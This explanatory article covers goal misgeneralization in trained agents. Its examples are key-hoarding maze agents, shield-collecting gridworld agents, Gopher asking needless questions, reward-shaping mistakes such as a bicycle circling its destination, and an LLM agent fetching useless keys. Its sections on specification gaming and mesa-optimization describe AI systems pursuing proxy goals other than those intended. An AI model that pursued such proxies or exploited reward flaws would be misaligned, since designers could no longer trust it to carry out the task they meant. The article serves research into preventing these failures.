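# When a Trained Agent Pursues a Means as an End: Instrumental Subgoals in Goal Misgeneralization

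## How can an agent rewarded only for an end learn to pursue the means?

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained AI agent stays competent after its surroundings change but pursues a goal other than the one its designers trained it for, even though the reward they used in training was correct. In one variety, the agent earns reward only for an end, learns to pursue a means to it, and keeps pursuing that means where it no longer leads to the end.

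Such agents are trained by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. The agent observes a situation, acts, and occasionally receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions from what it observes, to raise the total reward it can expect. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, for example, a reward loses one percent of its value for each step of delay. Training rarely covers every situation an agent will meet, and researchers call a change between the situations met in training and those met afterwards distribution shift.

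A chess player who cares only about winning will still protect the queen. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) uses this example to distinguish means from ends. Winning is the player's terminal goal, pursued for its own sake. Keeping the queen is an instrumental subgoal, worth achieving only because it helps achieve something else.

### A maze with keys and chests

In 2019 Matthew Barnett proposed a simple game in which an agent might confuse the means with the end. The agent moves through a maze that contains keys and chests. It picks up a key by stepping onto it, and it can carry any number of keys. If it steps onto a chest while carrying a key, it opens the chest and uses up both. The agent earns reward for each chest it opens and nothing for keys, so the intended objective (the goal that the training reward expresses) is to open chests.

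Barnett proposed training the agent in mazes with many chests and few keys. An agent that only looks for keys would do well there, because it would almost always run into chests on its way from one key to the next. The test mazes would have few chests and many keys, and the same agent would spend its time collecting keys it couldn't use. Langosco, Koch and colleagues later built the game, and in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) they report that agents went out of their way to collect surplus keys. They use the term behavioral objective for the goal that an agent appears to pursue, judging by its behavior, which in this case is collecting keys.

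Barnett compared the agent to humans. Calories were scarce for our ancestors, so craving them helped people survive and have children. Calories are no longer scarce, but the craving persists and sometimes harms people's ability to reproduce. In this analogy, evolution corresponds to training and calories correspond to keys. The analogy illustrates the pattern, but it is not evidence that a neural network will behave the same way.

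Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* describes an earlier version of this worry, "subgoal stomp", in which a subgoal displaces the goal it was meant to serve. One form that Yudkowsky considers is habituation, in which shortcuts that promote a subgoal accumulate and then trigger it where it makes no sense. Yudkowsky thought this a minor danger, because a capable AI would see such habits as errors and guard against them. But that argument assumes that the AI represents its goals explicitly and can inspect them, and nothing in Barnett's setup gives the agent either ability.

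The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Subgoal stomp* describes two ways a subgoal can replace the goal it was meant to serve. The agent's own goals may shift, as with a person who seeks wealth to live better and ends up caring only about money. Or the designer may give the system one of the designer's subgoals as its final goal, as when a manager who wants good software pays a bonus for every bug fixed and gets many easy bugs.

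Barnett's agent resembles the money-lover. It is rewarded only for chests, so its designers did not make the manager's mistake. Langosco and colleagues tell the two cases apart by scoring the bad behavior with the training reward. The behavior scores high if the reward was wrong, but low in goal misgeneralization, because the agent is pursuing something else. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) also distinguishes the phenomenon from "specification gaming", in which a system exploits a flaw in what its designers specified. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a system can have both faults at once.

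### How training reinforces a step that earns nothing

If a key earns no reward, why would training strengthen the act of picking one up? Many learning systems train a second component beside the policy. This is the critic, which estimates how much future reward a situation promises. Call its estimate V. After each action the algorithm computes

r + γV(next state) − V(current state)

where r is the reward that the action has just earned. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, lists this quantity among the standard learning signals. A positive value means that things went better than the critic expected, and the algorithm makes the action more likely in similar situations. A negative value makes it less likely.

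Early in training, the critic's estimates are uninformative, and only opening a chest produces much of a signal. Suppose the agent happens to pick up a key and then open a chest. The reward raises the critic's estimate for standing next to a chest with a key. The next time the agent reaches that position, the higher estimate acts as a positive signal before any reward arrives, and it raises the estimate for the position one step earlier. With repetition, the higher estimates spread backwards along the path until the estimate is higher with a key than without one.

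Suppose the critic estimates the agent's expected return at 0.6 just before it takes a key and 0.8 just after. Taking the key earns no reward (r = 0). With a discount factor of 0.99, the signal is 0 + 0.99 × 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.192. Because this is positive, the algorithm makes the agent more likely to pick up the key.

Learning to collect keys is not a malfunction, because keys in the training mazes do lead to chests, and an agent that ignored them would never open any. With an exact critic, the signal equals, on average, the advantage of the action, meaning how much better it is than what the policy does on average from that position. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that a learned critic passes its own errors on to the signal. A critic that has seen only mazes with too few keys has had no chance to learn that a spare key is worthless. An algorithm without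 a critic would also strengthen key-collecting if it waited until the end of the game and credited every action with all the reward that came after it. Practical systems mostly blend short-term and long-term estimates of this kind, using a method that *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Methods in Character Animation* (2022) describes as the de facto standard.

The signal fades once the behavior is reliable. If the agent always takes the key, the critic's estimate rises from 0.6 towards 0.792 and the difference shrinks to zero. The habit remains in the policy, though, and weakens only if the agent keeps learning while it collects keys that bring no reward. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, compare learned predictions of reward to secondary reinforcers in psychology, which lose their effect unless the primary reward keeps following them. So an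 agent will go on collecting useless keys only if it has stopped learning, or if its learning lags behind the change of maze.

### What the habit costs

This explains why an agent picks up the keys it needs, but not why it would pick up more. We can compare two simple policies to see why it might. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) provides the mixes of keys and chests, which it uses in its version of the game. The other numbers are invented. Every trip to a key or a chest takes 5 steps, and each chest gives a reward of 1, discounted by 0.99 per step. Agent C fetches a key, opens a chest and repeats. Agent K takes every key in the maze before it opens any chests.

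| Maze | C opens chests at steps | C earns | K opens chests at steps | K earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 keys, 10 chests | 10, 20, 30 | 2.46 | 20, 25, 30 | 2.34 |
| 10 keys, 3 chests | 10, 20, 30 | 2.46 | 55, 60, 65 | 1.64 |

In the maze with few keys, K earns about 5% less than C. Both agents open three chests by step 30, so K loses only through delay. The gap is even smaller in Barnett's mazes, where a key-hunter reaches chests along the way and doesn't need separate trips for them. With ten keys and three chests, K earns a third less than C. If episodes end at step 50, K opens no chests because it has only just picked up its tenth key.

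Collecting keys is thus a proxy goal: it calls for much the same behavior as the intended objective in training but not elsewhere. The maze with ten keys is a distinguishing level, one in which pursuing the proxy goal earns clearly less reward than pursuing the intended objective. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if such levels are rare enough in training, a policy devoted to the proxy goal can come within a hair of the best possible score. The core of the argument is short. Scale the total reward so that it always lies between 0 and 1, and let a share α of the training levels be distinguishing. On all other levels the proxy-pursuer loses nothing. On the distinguishing ones it loses at most 1, so its average loss is at most α. Real training stops somewhere short of perfection, say within ε of the best score. If α is no larger than ε, training can stop at the proxy-pursuer. (The mazes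 with three keys fit the theorem only approximately, since K does lose its 5% there.)

That establishes a possibility and no more. A theorem about which policies score well leaves open which of them a learning algorithm will find.

### Why training may settle on the keys

C does slightly better than K in training, so a perfect optimizer would end up with C. Langosco and colleagues suggest several reasons why an actual learning process might not.

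One possible reason is that the agent encounters the means more often than the reward. In Barnett's game, opening a chest uses up a key, so an agent can never open more chests than it has collected keys. Early in training, it will also collect some keys that it never uses. The agent therefore gets more chances to practise collecting keys than opening chests, which Langosco and colleagues suggest may explain what their agents learned.

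The proxy may also be simpler. "Go to the nearest key" is a rule about what is on the screen. Opening chests efficiently takes a conditional rule (with a key in hand, go to a chest; otherwise find a key), and the policy has to check its inventory to apply it. Neural networks and the algorithms that train them have inductive biases, meaning they learn some patterns more readily than others that fit the training data equally well. If those biases favor the simpler rule, and using it lowers reward in the training mazes by only a few percent, training does little to move the policy beyond it. Taking every key in sight loses the agent no reward in training if it sees only the squares around it and always passes a chest between one key and the next.

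An experiment supports the last reason, although it addressed a slightly different question. Langosco and colleagues cite a 2010 paper by Singh and colleagues for the observation that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when they train on a proxy. Singh and colleagues put a simple learner on a six-by-six grid with two boxes that could hold food. It had to open a closed box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions and judged each by the number of meals eaten over a lifetime of 10,000 steps, or 20,000 in a version where food appeared only in the second half. In both versions, the best reward function favored having a box half open as well as eating, and agents that learned from it ate more than agents whose reward depended only on eating. Some other reward functions favored half-open boxes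 too strongly and produced agents that kept opening boxes and neglected to eat.

Here the researchers searched for a helpful reward and then gave it to the agent, whereas Barnett's agent gets the true reward throughout and could acquire a proxy only through what its policy learns. The researchers' result makes it plausible that a proxy can serve a limited learner well, but it does not establish that ordinary training will instill one.

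### When the reward itself pays for the means

When a designer makes this mistake by writing a reward function that rewards a means, the damage can be far greater than it was for Agent K. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows this with a three-state example. The agent receives a reward of 0 in the common state, −1 in the middle state, which is the instrumental goal, and a large reward M in the third state, which is the terminal goal. At each step the agent chooses to move or to stay. Moving out of the common state succeeds only with a small probability ε. Moving from the middle state always leads to the terminal goal, and from there the agent returns to the common state.

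With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves spends about 100 steps per round in the common state, then one step in each of the other two. It earns 99 every 102 steps, or 0.97 per step, and no policy does better. The worst policy goes to the middle state and stays there, earning −1 per step.

Now suppose the designer, knowing that the middle state leads to the terminal goal, gives it a reward of M/20, here 5, and changes nothing else. Under this altered reward, an agent that always moves collects 105 every 102 steps, or 1.03 per step, while an agent that stays in the middle collects 5 per step. A strong optimizer will learn to stay, and so do as badly as possible by the true reward. A weaker one that never discovered the benefit of staying would keep moving and earn a true reward of 0.97 per step. With these numbers, any reward above 0.99 for the middle state makes staying there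 the better policy under the altered reward, and that threshold is less than a hundredth of the reward for the terminal goal.

Marklund and colleagues describe the mistake more generally as a blend of reward and value, the future reward expected from a state under the best policy. A blend of degree β gives weight 1 − β to the true reward and β to value. In the example, the middle state's value is about 97 higher than the common state's, because the prize is one step away. At β = 0.01, the blended reward for staying in the middle state is about −0.02 per step, and moving on is still better. At β = 0.03, it is 1.94, against 1.00 for moving on, so the optimizer stays. Their theorem shows that for any β above 0, if M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that is optimal for the blended reward earns a true reward of −1. M and ε are chosen after β, however, and in any fixed environment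 a small enough β does no harm.

Marklund and colleagues trace this sensitivity to two features of the environment. The agent cannot often visit the state with the big reward, and it can occupy a promising but unrewarding state without limit. Barnett's maze lacks the second feature because each key disappears when the agent takes it, so Agent K wastes time but eventually runs out of keys.

Designers have long made this mistake when writing reward functions by hand. The extended version by Marklund and colleagues describes a simulated bicycle that earned reward for getting closer to its destination and learned to circle it forever. The mistake can also occur when a system learns its reward function from people's choices between short clips of behavior. People tend to prefer the clip that ends in a promising position, while the usual method assumes that they judge only what happens within the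 clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the clips are single steps and people choose this way, then with unlimited data the learned reward is the value function plus a constant, which completely conflates means and ends. They cite an agent that played the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a learned reward. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and the agent stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely.

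The critic's estimate V also measures promise, and it enters the learning signal of every agent that trains with a critic. The signal doesn't reward the agent for staying in a promising position, because it subtracts the current position's estimate from the discounted estimate of the next one. An agent that stands still in a position worth 0.8 gets a signal of 0.99 × 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.008, whereas a reward function that included the estimate would give it 0.8 at every step. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell used the same kind of subtraction to let designers reward progress without changing which policies are best.

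## What have experiments found, and what made the behavior go away?

### Keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues built Barnett's game by adapting *Heist*, a maze game from Procgen, a suite of simple video games with automatically generated levels. Their agent received each maze as an image and had no memory of earlier images. They trained it for 200 million steps in 100,000 mazes with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that trains a policy and a critic together. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had the opposite ratio.

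In the test mazes, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. It still opened chests along the way. The game shows the keys the agent is carrying as icons in the top right corner of the image. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach these icons while chests remained unopened, even though reaching them would not have given it more keys. This suggests that the policy had learned to head for anything that looks like a key.

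The main text gives no rate for how often the agent hoarded keys, only words such as "routinely" and "occasionally". A graph in the appendix shows that average reward over the course of training was much lower in the test mazes than in the training mazes. That graph doesn't measure hoarding, because an agent would also earn less if it got lost or if the test mazes had fewer chests it could open. Langosco and colleagues did report a rate for another maze experiment in the same paper, in which an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials. For keys and chests, they report only that the behavior was consistent across several training runs with different random seeds.

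### Spare shields and pointless questions

*Goal Misgeneralization*, by a team at DeepMind, cites the keys experiment but does not repeat it. Two of its own experiments show nearly the same pattern.

The first is a game called Monster Gridworld. The agent moves around a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. It gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point each time it collides with a monster. Picking up a shield earns nothing, but if a monster runs into an agent that has a shield, the monster and the shield both disappear. Shields are therefore worth collecting only while monsters remain.

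The team trained some agents on 25-step episodes and others on 100- or 200-step episodes, then tested all of them for 200 steps. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so the agents trained on short episodes rarely saw a grid without them. In the longer test, these agents often played well enough to destroy all the monsters, which caused a distribution shift, and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples.

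Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes. Once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields about as often as an agent that moves at random. Agents trained on 25-step episodes fell between the extremes, collecting fewer shields and more apples after the monsters were gone but not switching fully to apples. For each episode length, the team trained ten agents, dropped the best and the worst, and averaged the results of the other eight.

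The comparison is cleaner than the one in the keys experiment because it includes agents that learned the intended objective in the same game. But we can infer little from it about how often the problem would arise by itself, because the team set out to produce the effect and had to adjust the game to get it. In an early version, the agents simply ran away from the monsters, so the team made the monsters faster.

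The second experiment used Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The team gave it a short instruction and ten sample dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions such as q + f. Each sample expression had exactly two unknowns, and the computer asked for both values before it answered. The team then tested Gopher on expressions with zero to three unknowns. With one or three, it generally asked for the values it needed. With none, it still asked a question, although the instruction had told it to give the result when it knew all the values. For example, given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" and answered 8 after the user replied.

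The test was motivated by the idea that a system whose task requires it to gather information might learn to value gathering information for its own sake. Gopher's questions are consistent with that idea, but all ten samples open with a question, and a model that continues text in the style of its prompt may have picked up the rule "start with a question". Gopher did not simply copy the number of questions, since it adapted to one and three unknowns. But a habit of opening with a question would produce the same behavior here as a goal of querying the user at least once. Gopher received no reward in this experiment and its parameters did not change, so a critic's learning signal played no part.

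The team tried other ideas that failed. In one, they guessed that a model that had learned to summarize news would treat stating facts as important and would invent facts when it summarized essays that had none. The model sometimes made up facts, but its behavior was too erratic to look like the competent pursuit of a goal.

### How much variety does training need?

Longer training episodes fixed the behavior in Monster Gridworld because the agents then experienced a grid without monsters. Varying the training environments does not help if the wrong feature varies. The 100,000 training mazes in the keys experiment had different layouts, but keys were scarce in all of them.

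A little of the right variety in training can do much to prevent this behavior. In CoinRun, another Procgen game, the agent earns its reward by reaching a coin. If the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level in training, the agent learns to run to the end and often passes the coin when it is somewhere else. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. The DeepMind team repeated the experiment with the coin placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training, and the agents also learned to go for coins in the other four fifths.

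Stopping the misgeneralization took more distinguishing levels in the keys-and-chests game. Abdel Sadek and colleagues wrote their own version of the game, with mazes of 13 by 13 squares. Its levels have either 3 keys and 10 chests or, in distinguishing levels, 10 keys and 3 chests, as in the earlier table. An episode ends when the agent has opened as many chests as the level allows, or after 128 steps. The researchers trained some agents with no distinguishing levels and others with shares ranging from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, then tested every agent on distinguishing levels. Under ordinary training, which draws levels at random from a fixed mix, agents kept misgeneralizing until the share reached about 1 in 10.

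To check that low scores came from hoarding, the researchers also recorded how many keys the agents carried on average. A distinguishing level has only three chests, so an agent with more than three keys has taken more than it can use. Agents that scored worse also carried more keys. This is better evidence than a reward curve alone, but we can't tell from an average what fraction of episodes involved hoarding.

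The discount factor may help explain why 10% was necessary. Both teams used 0.999, whereas the earlier table assumed 0.99. At 0.999, Agent K, which takes every key first, would earn only 0.5% less than Agent C in a maze with 3 keys and 4% less in a maze with 10. Detours for keys greatly reduce the reward mainly when the agent uses up its 128 steps and misses chests.

The 10% figure varies even within this set of games. In a similar game, where a mouse should find cheese but can learn to look for a dish instead, ordinary training needed only about 1% distinguishing levels. The researchers had encoded the dish's position six times in the agent's input and the cheese's only once, to make the dish easier to learn. When they encoded each once, agents were fairly robust even with very few distinguishing levels.

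Longer training helped a little. In the dish game with one distinguishing level in a thousand, ordinary training gradually stopped producing dish-seekers as it continued past the usual 200 million steps. With rarer distinguishing levels, ordinary training still did worse than most of the alternative methods described below, even after 1.5 billion steps.

Changing the training data can also make agents worse in other situations. Agents trained only on mazes with 10 keys did worse in mazes with 3. The designer also has to know what to vary. *Goal Misgeneralization* gives the example of an assistant that learned to arrange someone's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic and keeps booking restaurants during it. Few designers would have thought to include a pandemic in the training data.

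### Two theorems

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose automatically searching for levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy. They support this proposal with two theorems about what different training objectives permit.

Let J(π, D) be the expected total reward of policy π on a mix of levels D, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let J\*(D) be the highest expected total reward of any policy on D. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of the training mix T and a larger share β of the mix D that the agent encounters after training. On each distinguishing level, some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than δ short of the best true reward. On all other levels, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended objective.

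The first theorem concerns ordinary training, which tries to maximize J(π, T) and stops within ε of the maximum. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that pursues the proxy goal perfectly on D and satisfies both

J(π, T) ≥ J\*(T) − ε

J(π, D) < J\*(D) − βδ

The first line holds because, as the previous section argued, the policy can lose at most α in training. The second holds because the policy loses more than δ on each distinguishing level, and these levels make up a share β of D. Suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing, training stops within 2% of the best score, all later levels are distinguishing, and δ is 0.3. Then training can end with a policy that will lose more than 0.3 afterwards.

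The second theorem replaces the average score with regret, the gap between the best possible reward on a level and what the policy earns there:

G(π, D) = J\*(D) − J(π, D)

Imagine an adversary that always picks the mix of levels on which the policy has the most regret. The training objective, called minimax expected regret, is to make this worst case as small as possible. If training gets within ε of the minimum, then for every mix D that can be made from the available levels,

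J(π, D) ≥ J\*(D) − ε

Because the policy can see the whole level, some policy plays every level perfectly, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on the worst mix of levels, and therefore on any other mix. A key-hoarder that loses 0.3 on distinguishing levels cannot pass this test with an ε of 0.02, however rare those levels were in the original training mix.

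If the adversary finds mixes whose regret is up to η below the true worst case, the guaranteed bound on the loss grows from ε to ε + η. The guarantee also requires the trainer to be able to produce the relevant levels and have a correct reward for them.

If the agent cannot see everything, two levels may look the same but call for different actions, so no policy can be optimal on both and some regret is unavoidable. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, point out that once the agent reaches the minimax regret bound on all levels, the adversary will only choose levels where regret cannot fall further. Learning can then stall, even though the agent could still improve on other levels.

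### Training on high-regret levels

A practical method needs a way to find high-regret levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two existing methods that keep a store of 4,096 levels. Prioritized level replay samples new levels from the original mix, estimates the agent's regret on each, keeps those with the highest estimates and trains the agent on them. ACCEL does the same, but also makes small random changes to stored levels, such as moving a wall or a key, and keeps the results if their regret is high. In the main experiments these changes never altered the number of keys or chests, so they could make more distinguishing levels from those ACCEL had already found but could not create the first one.

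Estimating regret requires knowing how well an ideal agent would do. For one set of runs, the researchers computed this exactly by having a program check every possible order of collecting the objects, of which there are 21,600 with three usable keys or chests. With these exact values, both methods selected distinguishing levels far more often than they occurred in the original mix. ACCEL then prevented misgeneralization in all three of the researchers' games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels they tried, down to 1 in 100,000. A training run of the keys game took about 110 minutes with ACCEL, compared with 60 for ordinary training.

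Most real tasks don't allow such a calculation, so the researchers also tried an estimate that any training run can produce, the highest reward the agent has ever earned on a level minus its current average there. With this estimate, the methods no longer favored distinguishing levels in the keys game, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the best possible reward is 2.9 on each of two levels. On the level with 10 keys, a hoarding agent averages 1.0 and has never earned more than 1.2. On the level with 3 keys, it averages 2.5 and once earned 2.9.

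| Level | Exact regret | Estimate from past rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 10 keys, 3 chests | 2.9 − 1.0 = 1.9 | 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.2 |
| 3 keys, 10 chests | 2.9 − 2.5 = 0.4 | 2.9 − 2.5 = 0.4 |

The first level ranks higher on the exact figures, but the second ranks higher on the estimates. An agent that hoards keys rarely happens to get a high reward where chests are scarce, so its own record doesn't show how badly it is doing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the biased estimates hurt ACCEL more than prioritized level replay because ACCEL is more flexible and so could be misdirected further.

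The researchers also tried training on the levels where the agent scored lowest, which is simpler because it doesn't require knowing the best possible score. The agents did not learn to play even the ordinary levels well. In a game where a mouse looks for cheese, typically about 80% of the stored levels had walls that cut the cheese off completely. Such a level has the lowest possible score but no regret, because no agent could do better.

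In a further experiment, ACCEL could also edit a level to switch it between few keys and many. With either way of estimating regret, it then filled its store with distinguishing levels even when the original mix contained none. But the researchers had built that switch into the editing program, and designers working on a less familiar task might not know which features their editor needs to change.

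### Language-model agents

All of this work on keys used small networks trained from scratch on one game. A more recent paper, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), trained maze agents to seek objects of a certain color and shape, then tried to predict which objects they would choose in new mazes. This tests which features of a goal carry over, but none of the objects is a means to another. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a language-model agent on a task where some means was useful and then tested it where that means was useless.

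The closest experiment tested a model without task-specific training. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, move through a grid to a goal square. The model saw the grid as text and chose one move at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, the key had no use, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of the moves that did not shorten its path to the goal, 75% went toward the key. It still reached the goal in 98.9% of the runs without a door.

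In a third layout, two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key 67% of the time. It reached the goal in 71% of runs, compared with 76% in identical grids without a key.

The model behaves much like Barnett's agent, but the cause may be different. The researchers did not train the model on grids where keys opened doors, so no reward in this task could have reinforced picking up keys. The model may have learned from text about games that keys are worth having, or it may have taken the mention of a key in its instructions as a hint to fetch one.

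## Does the agent value the means, or only act as if it did?

"The agent pursues keys" may describe only where the agent walks, or it may also describe what its network computes. The experiments described so far mostly support the first reading. People who have discussed the game disagree about whether the network searches for ways to get keys, responds to several learned influences, or follows a fixed routine.

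### A goal as a description of behavior

DeepMind's *Goal Misgeneralization* attributes goals to a model based on its behavior. A model's behavior is consistent with a goal in some setting if the model performs the corresponding task well there without further tuning. The model is capable of a task if a little tuning would make it perform well, and a model that misgeneralizes must still be capable of the intended task. These definitions don't require the model to represent a goal internally or desire to reach it. They draw on the "intentional stance", the idea that we may treat a system as having beliefs and desires when this helps us predict what it will do.

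This approach applies to any learning system, and an observer can use it without knowing how the network works. But it risks attributing goals too easily. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* points out that an observer can always construct a consistent preference ordering that fits what an agent did, by ranking what happened above what didn't. For example, an agent stuck against a wall would count as preferring to be stuck.

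The DeepMind team therefore looks for a nontrivial task on which the model gets close to the best possible score. Their agents meet this standard only loosely. The agents that kept collecting shields also ate some apples, so the team judged that the agents' goal was somewhere between always preferring shields and preferring them only when monsters are around.

Attributing a goal to an agent is also more informative if the goal predicts choices that weren't used to infer it. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, the researchers fitted a score for each object to three quarters of an agent's choices between pairs, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often in the remaining pairs. About 90% of these predictions were correct. The agents had trained with only one object in the maze at a time, so training had not forced their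 choices between two objects to be consistent.

Langosco and colleagues use a more formal test, which compares two explanations of a path τ. Under one, the path comes from an agent pursuing some reward function R. Under the other, it comes from a "device" d, a policy that responds to observations without optimizing anything:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × P(R), summed over reward functions

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × P(d), summed over devices

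P(R) and P(d) are the weights of each possibility before anyone sees the path. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the policy earns little reward in the new setting and the agent explanation is more likely on average.

In an invented example, a robot walks straight to one of 100 squares, any of which might have been its goal. The agent explanation is that the robot was pursuing that square. The device explanation is that it was following a table that lists one of four moves for each thing it can observe. If the walk involves eight different observations, only one table in 4⁸, or 65,536, fits the robot's moves, while one goal in 100 does, so the agent explanation is about 655 times as likely. But if the walk involves only two observations (go on when the way is clear, turn left at a wall), one table in 16 fits, and the device explanation is about six times as likely.

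On a 20-by-20 grid, Langosco and colleagues' calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that walks to a misplaced goal were goal-directed. For a walker that moved at random until it stumbled onto a memorized route, the probability was 0.07. But a program had generated these walks to imitate each kind of policy, and the researchers did not apply the test to the network that hoarded keys. They warn that sensible weights for goals are hard to choose and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments. The result also depends on the choice of devices. The rule "approach the nearest key" would need a huge table, but it may be easy for a network that processes images to learn.

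### Does the network search for ways to get keys?

Barnett proposed the game as a way to produce mesa-optimization, in which a trained model runs its own optimization process. Such a model might consider possible plans, score them against an internal objective and act on the best. If that objective were the number of keys held, keys would be the agent's terminal goal in a fairly literal sense. An agent that doesn't plan has no ends or means in this sense, so it may be wrong to call its keys either terminal or instrumental.

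Ordinary training can produce search in an agent that has no built-in planner. *Searching for Goals* describes work by Taufeeque, Bush and colleagues, who found a form of bidirectional search in a game-playing agent trained this way. The search works forwards from the present situation and backwards from the goal. The network that hoarded keys could conceivably do something similar, but it has no memory, so it would have to plan from scratch with every image.

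Barnett suggested testing the trained agent in mazes much larger than those in training and comparing it with two hard-coded agents, one that collects keys as efficiently as possible and one that opens as many chests as possible. If the trained agent behaved more like the key collector, that would be strong evidence that it had learned the wrong objective. Langosco and colleagues built the game but did not report this comparison.

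Even a close match would not settle whether the agent uses search. One commenter on Barnett's proposal doubted that key collecting would count as mesa-optimization if the policy was very simple, since a simple rule and a planner can make the same moves. Langosco and colleagues also say that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization and that goal misgeneralization can occur without it.

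Another commenter asked why it should matter whether the agent searches, since the danger comes from skills that carry over to new situations when the objective does not. It may not matter in mazes like the test mazes, but it would if the situation changed further, because a planner might reach keys in a way that training had never reinforced, such as a detour through a newly opened gap.

An obvious candidate for the internal objective is the critic's estimate of future reward. Langosco and colleagues tested this in CoinRun with an agent trained on levels where the coin was always next to the wall at the end. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the agent reached the wall, so a policy that sought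 high estimates should have stayed there or turned back. Instead, the agent passed through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall.

The policy and the critic are separate outputs of one network, and the agent doesn't use the critic when it chooses a move. The critic's estimates shape the policy during training, but they don't show what the trained policy pursues, so a high estimate for holding a key wouldn't show that the policy values keys. The CoinRun result could come from a policy that searches for ways to get further right, but a habit of moving right would be a much simpler explanation.

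### Shard theory

In *Shard Theory*, a series of essays on the AI Alignment Forum, Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) offer an account that requires neither a planner nor a single goal. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research center where Turner then worked, defines shards as "contextually activated influences on decision-making" that reinforcement creates. If a person finds it rewarding to see a friend smile, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Those thoughts then become more likely to guide the person in similar situations.

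*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) applies the same idea to AI. If someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can, each press strengthens the computations that got the trash into the can, such as a rule for grabbing trash in the center of view. If the robot wasn't computing anything about the button, the press can't strengthen thoughts about the button. Turner therefore expects such training to produce a robot that cares about trash more than about reward.

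Turner argues that while training selects for agents that earn a lot of reward, it selects just as strongly for anything that always goes along with reward. In Barnett's game, taking a key is one of those things.

On this view, training in the mazes could produce a key shard, which draws the agent towards keys, and a chest shard, which draws it towards chests when it has a key. Both can exist in the same network, and neither has to be the agent's terminal goal. The chest shard takes over once there are no keys left to collect, which happens quickly when keys are scarce. If keys are plentiful, the key shard stays active and the agent hoards them.

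The best evidence for this kind of structure comes from a different maze. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied one of Langosco and colleagues' networks, which had been trained to move a mouse to cheese that was always somewhere in the five-by-five region at the top right. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, and in some mazes reached neither. Turner, who co-wrote the paper, argues that "go to the corner" cannot be the whole goal even in training, since a mouse that stopped on reaching the corner region would often miss the cheese.

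Mini and colleagues examined 5,000 mazes in which the mouse had to choose between a path to the cheese and a path to the corner. Using three distances, they predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese. Always guessing "yes" would have been right 71.4% of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they had accounted for the walking distance. An agent with a single goal might also make different choices in different mazes, for example by giving up on cheese that was too far to walk to, but a good planner has no reason to care that the cheese is just behind a wall if the way around is long. The researchers conclude that seeing the cheese nearby activates the mouse's pursuit of it.

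They also looked inside the network. In a layer about halfway through, 11 of 128 channels (grids of numbers that roughly correspond to places in the maze) tracked the position of the cheese. They replaced the numbers in these channels with those the network produced for another maze. If the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, the mouse's most likely move at the choice point changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% if the cheese was in the same place. Changing one of the layer's 32,768 numbers often sent the mouse to a chosen spot, though this didn't work for some spots.

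One commenter thought such a channel more likely encodes the agent's belief about where the cheese is than a motive. Turner replied that any motivation must eventually break down into simpler computations that don't look like motivations, and that this channel is part of what draws the mouse to the cheese. That seems right, but changing a planner's belief about where the cheese is would also redirect the planner. The edits show that the network uses the cheese's position. The case for shards rests more on the mouse's inconsistent choices.

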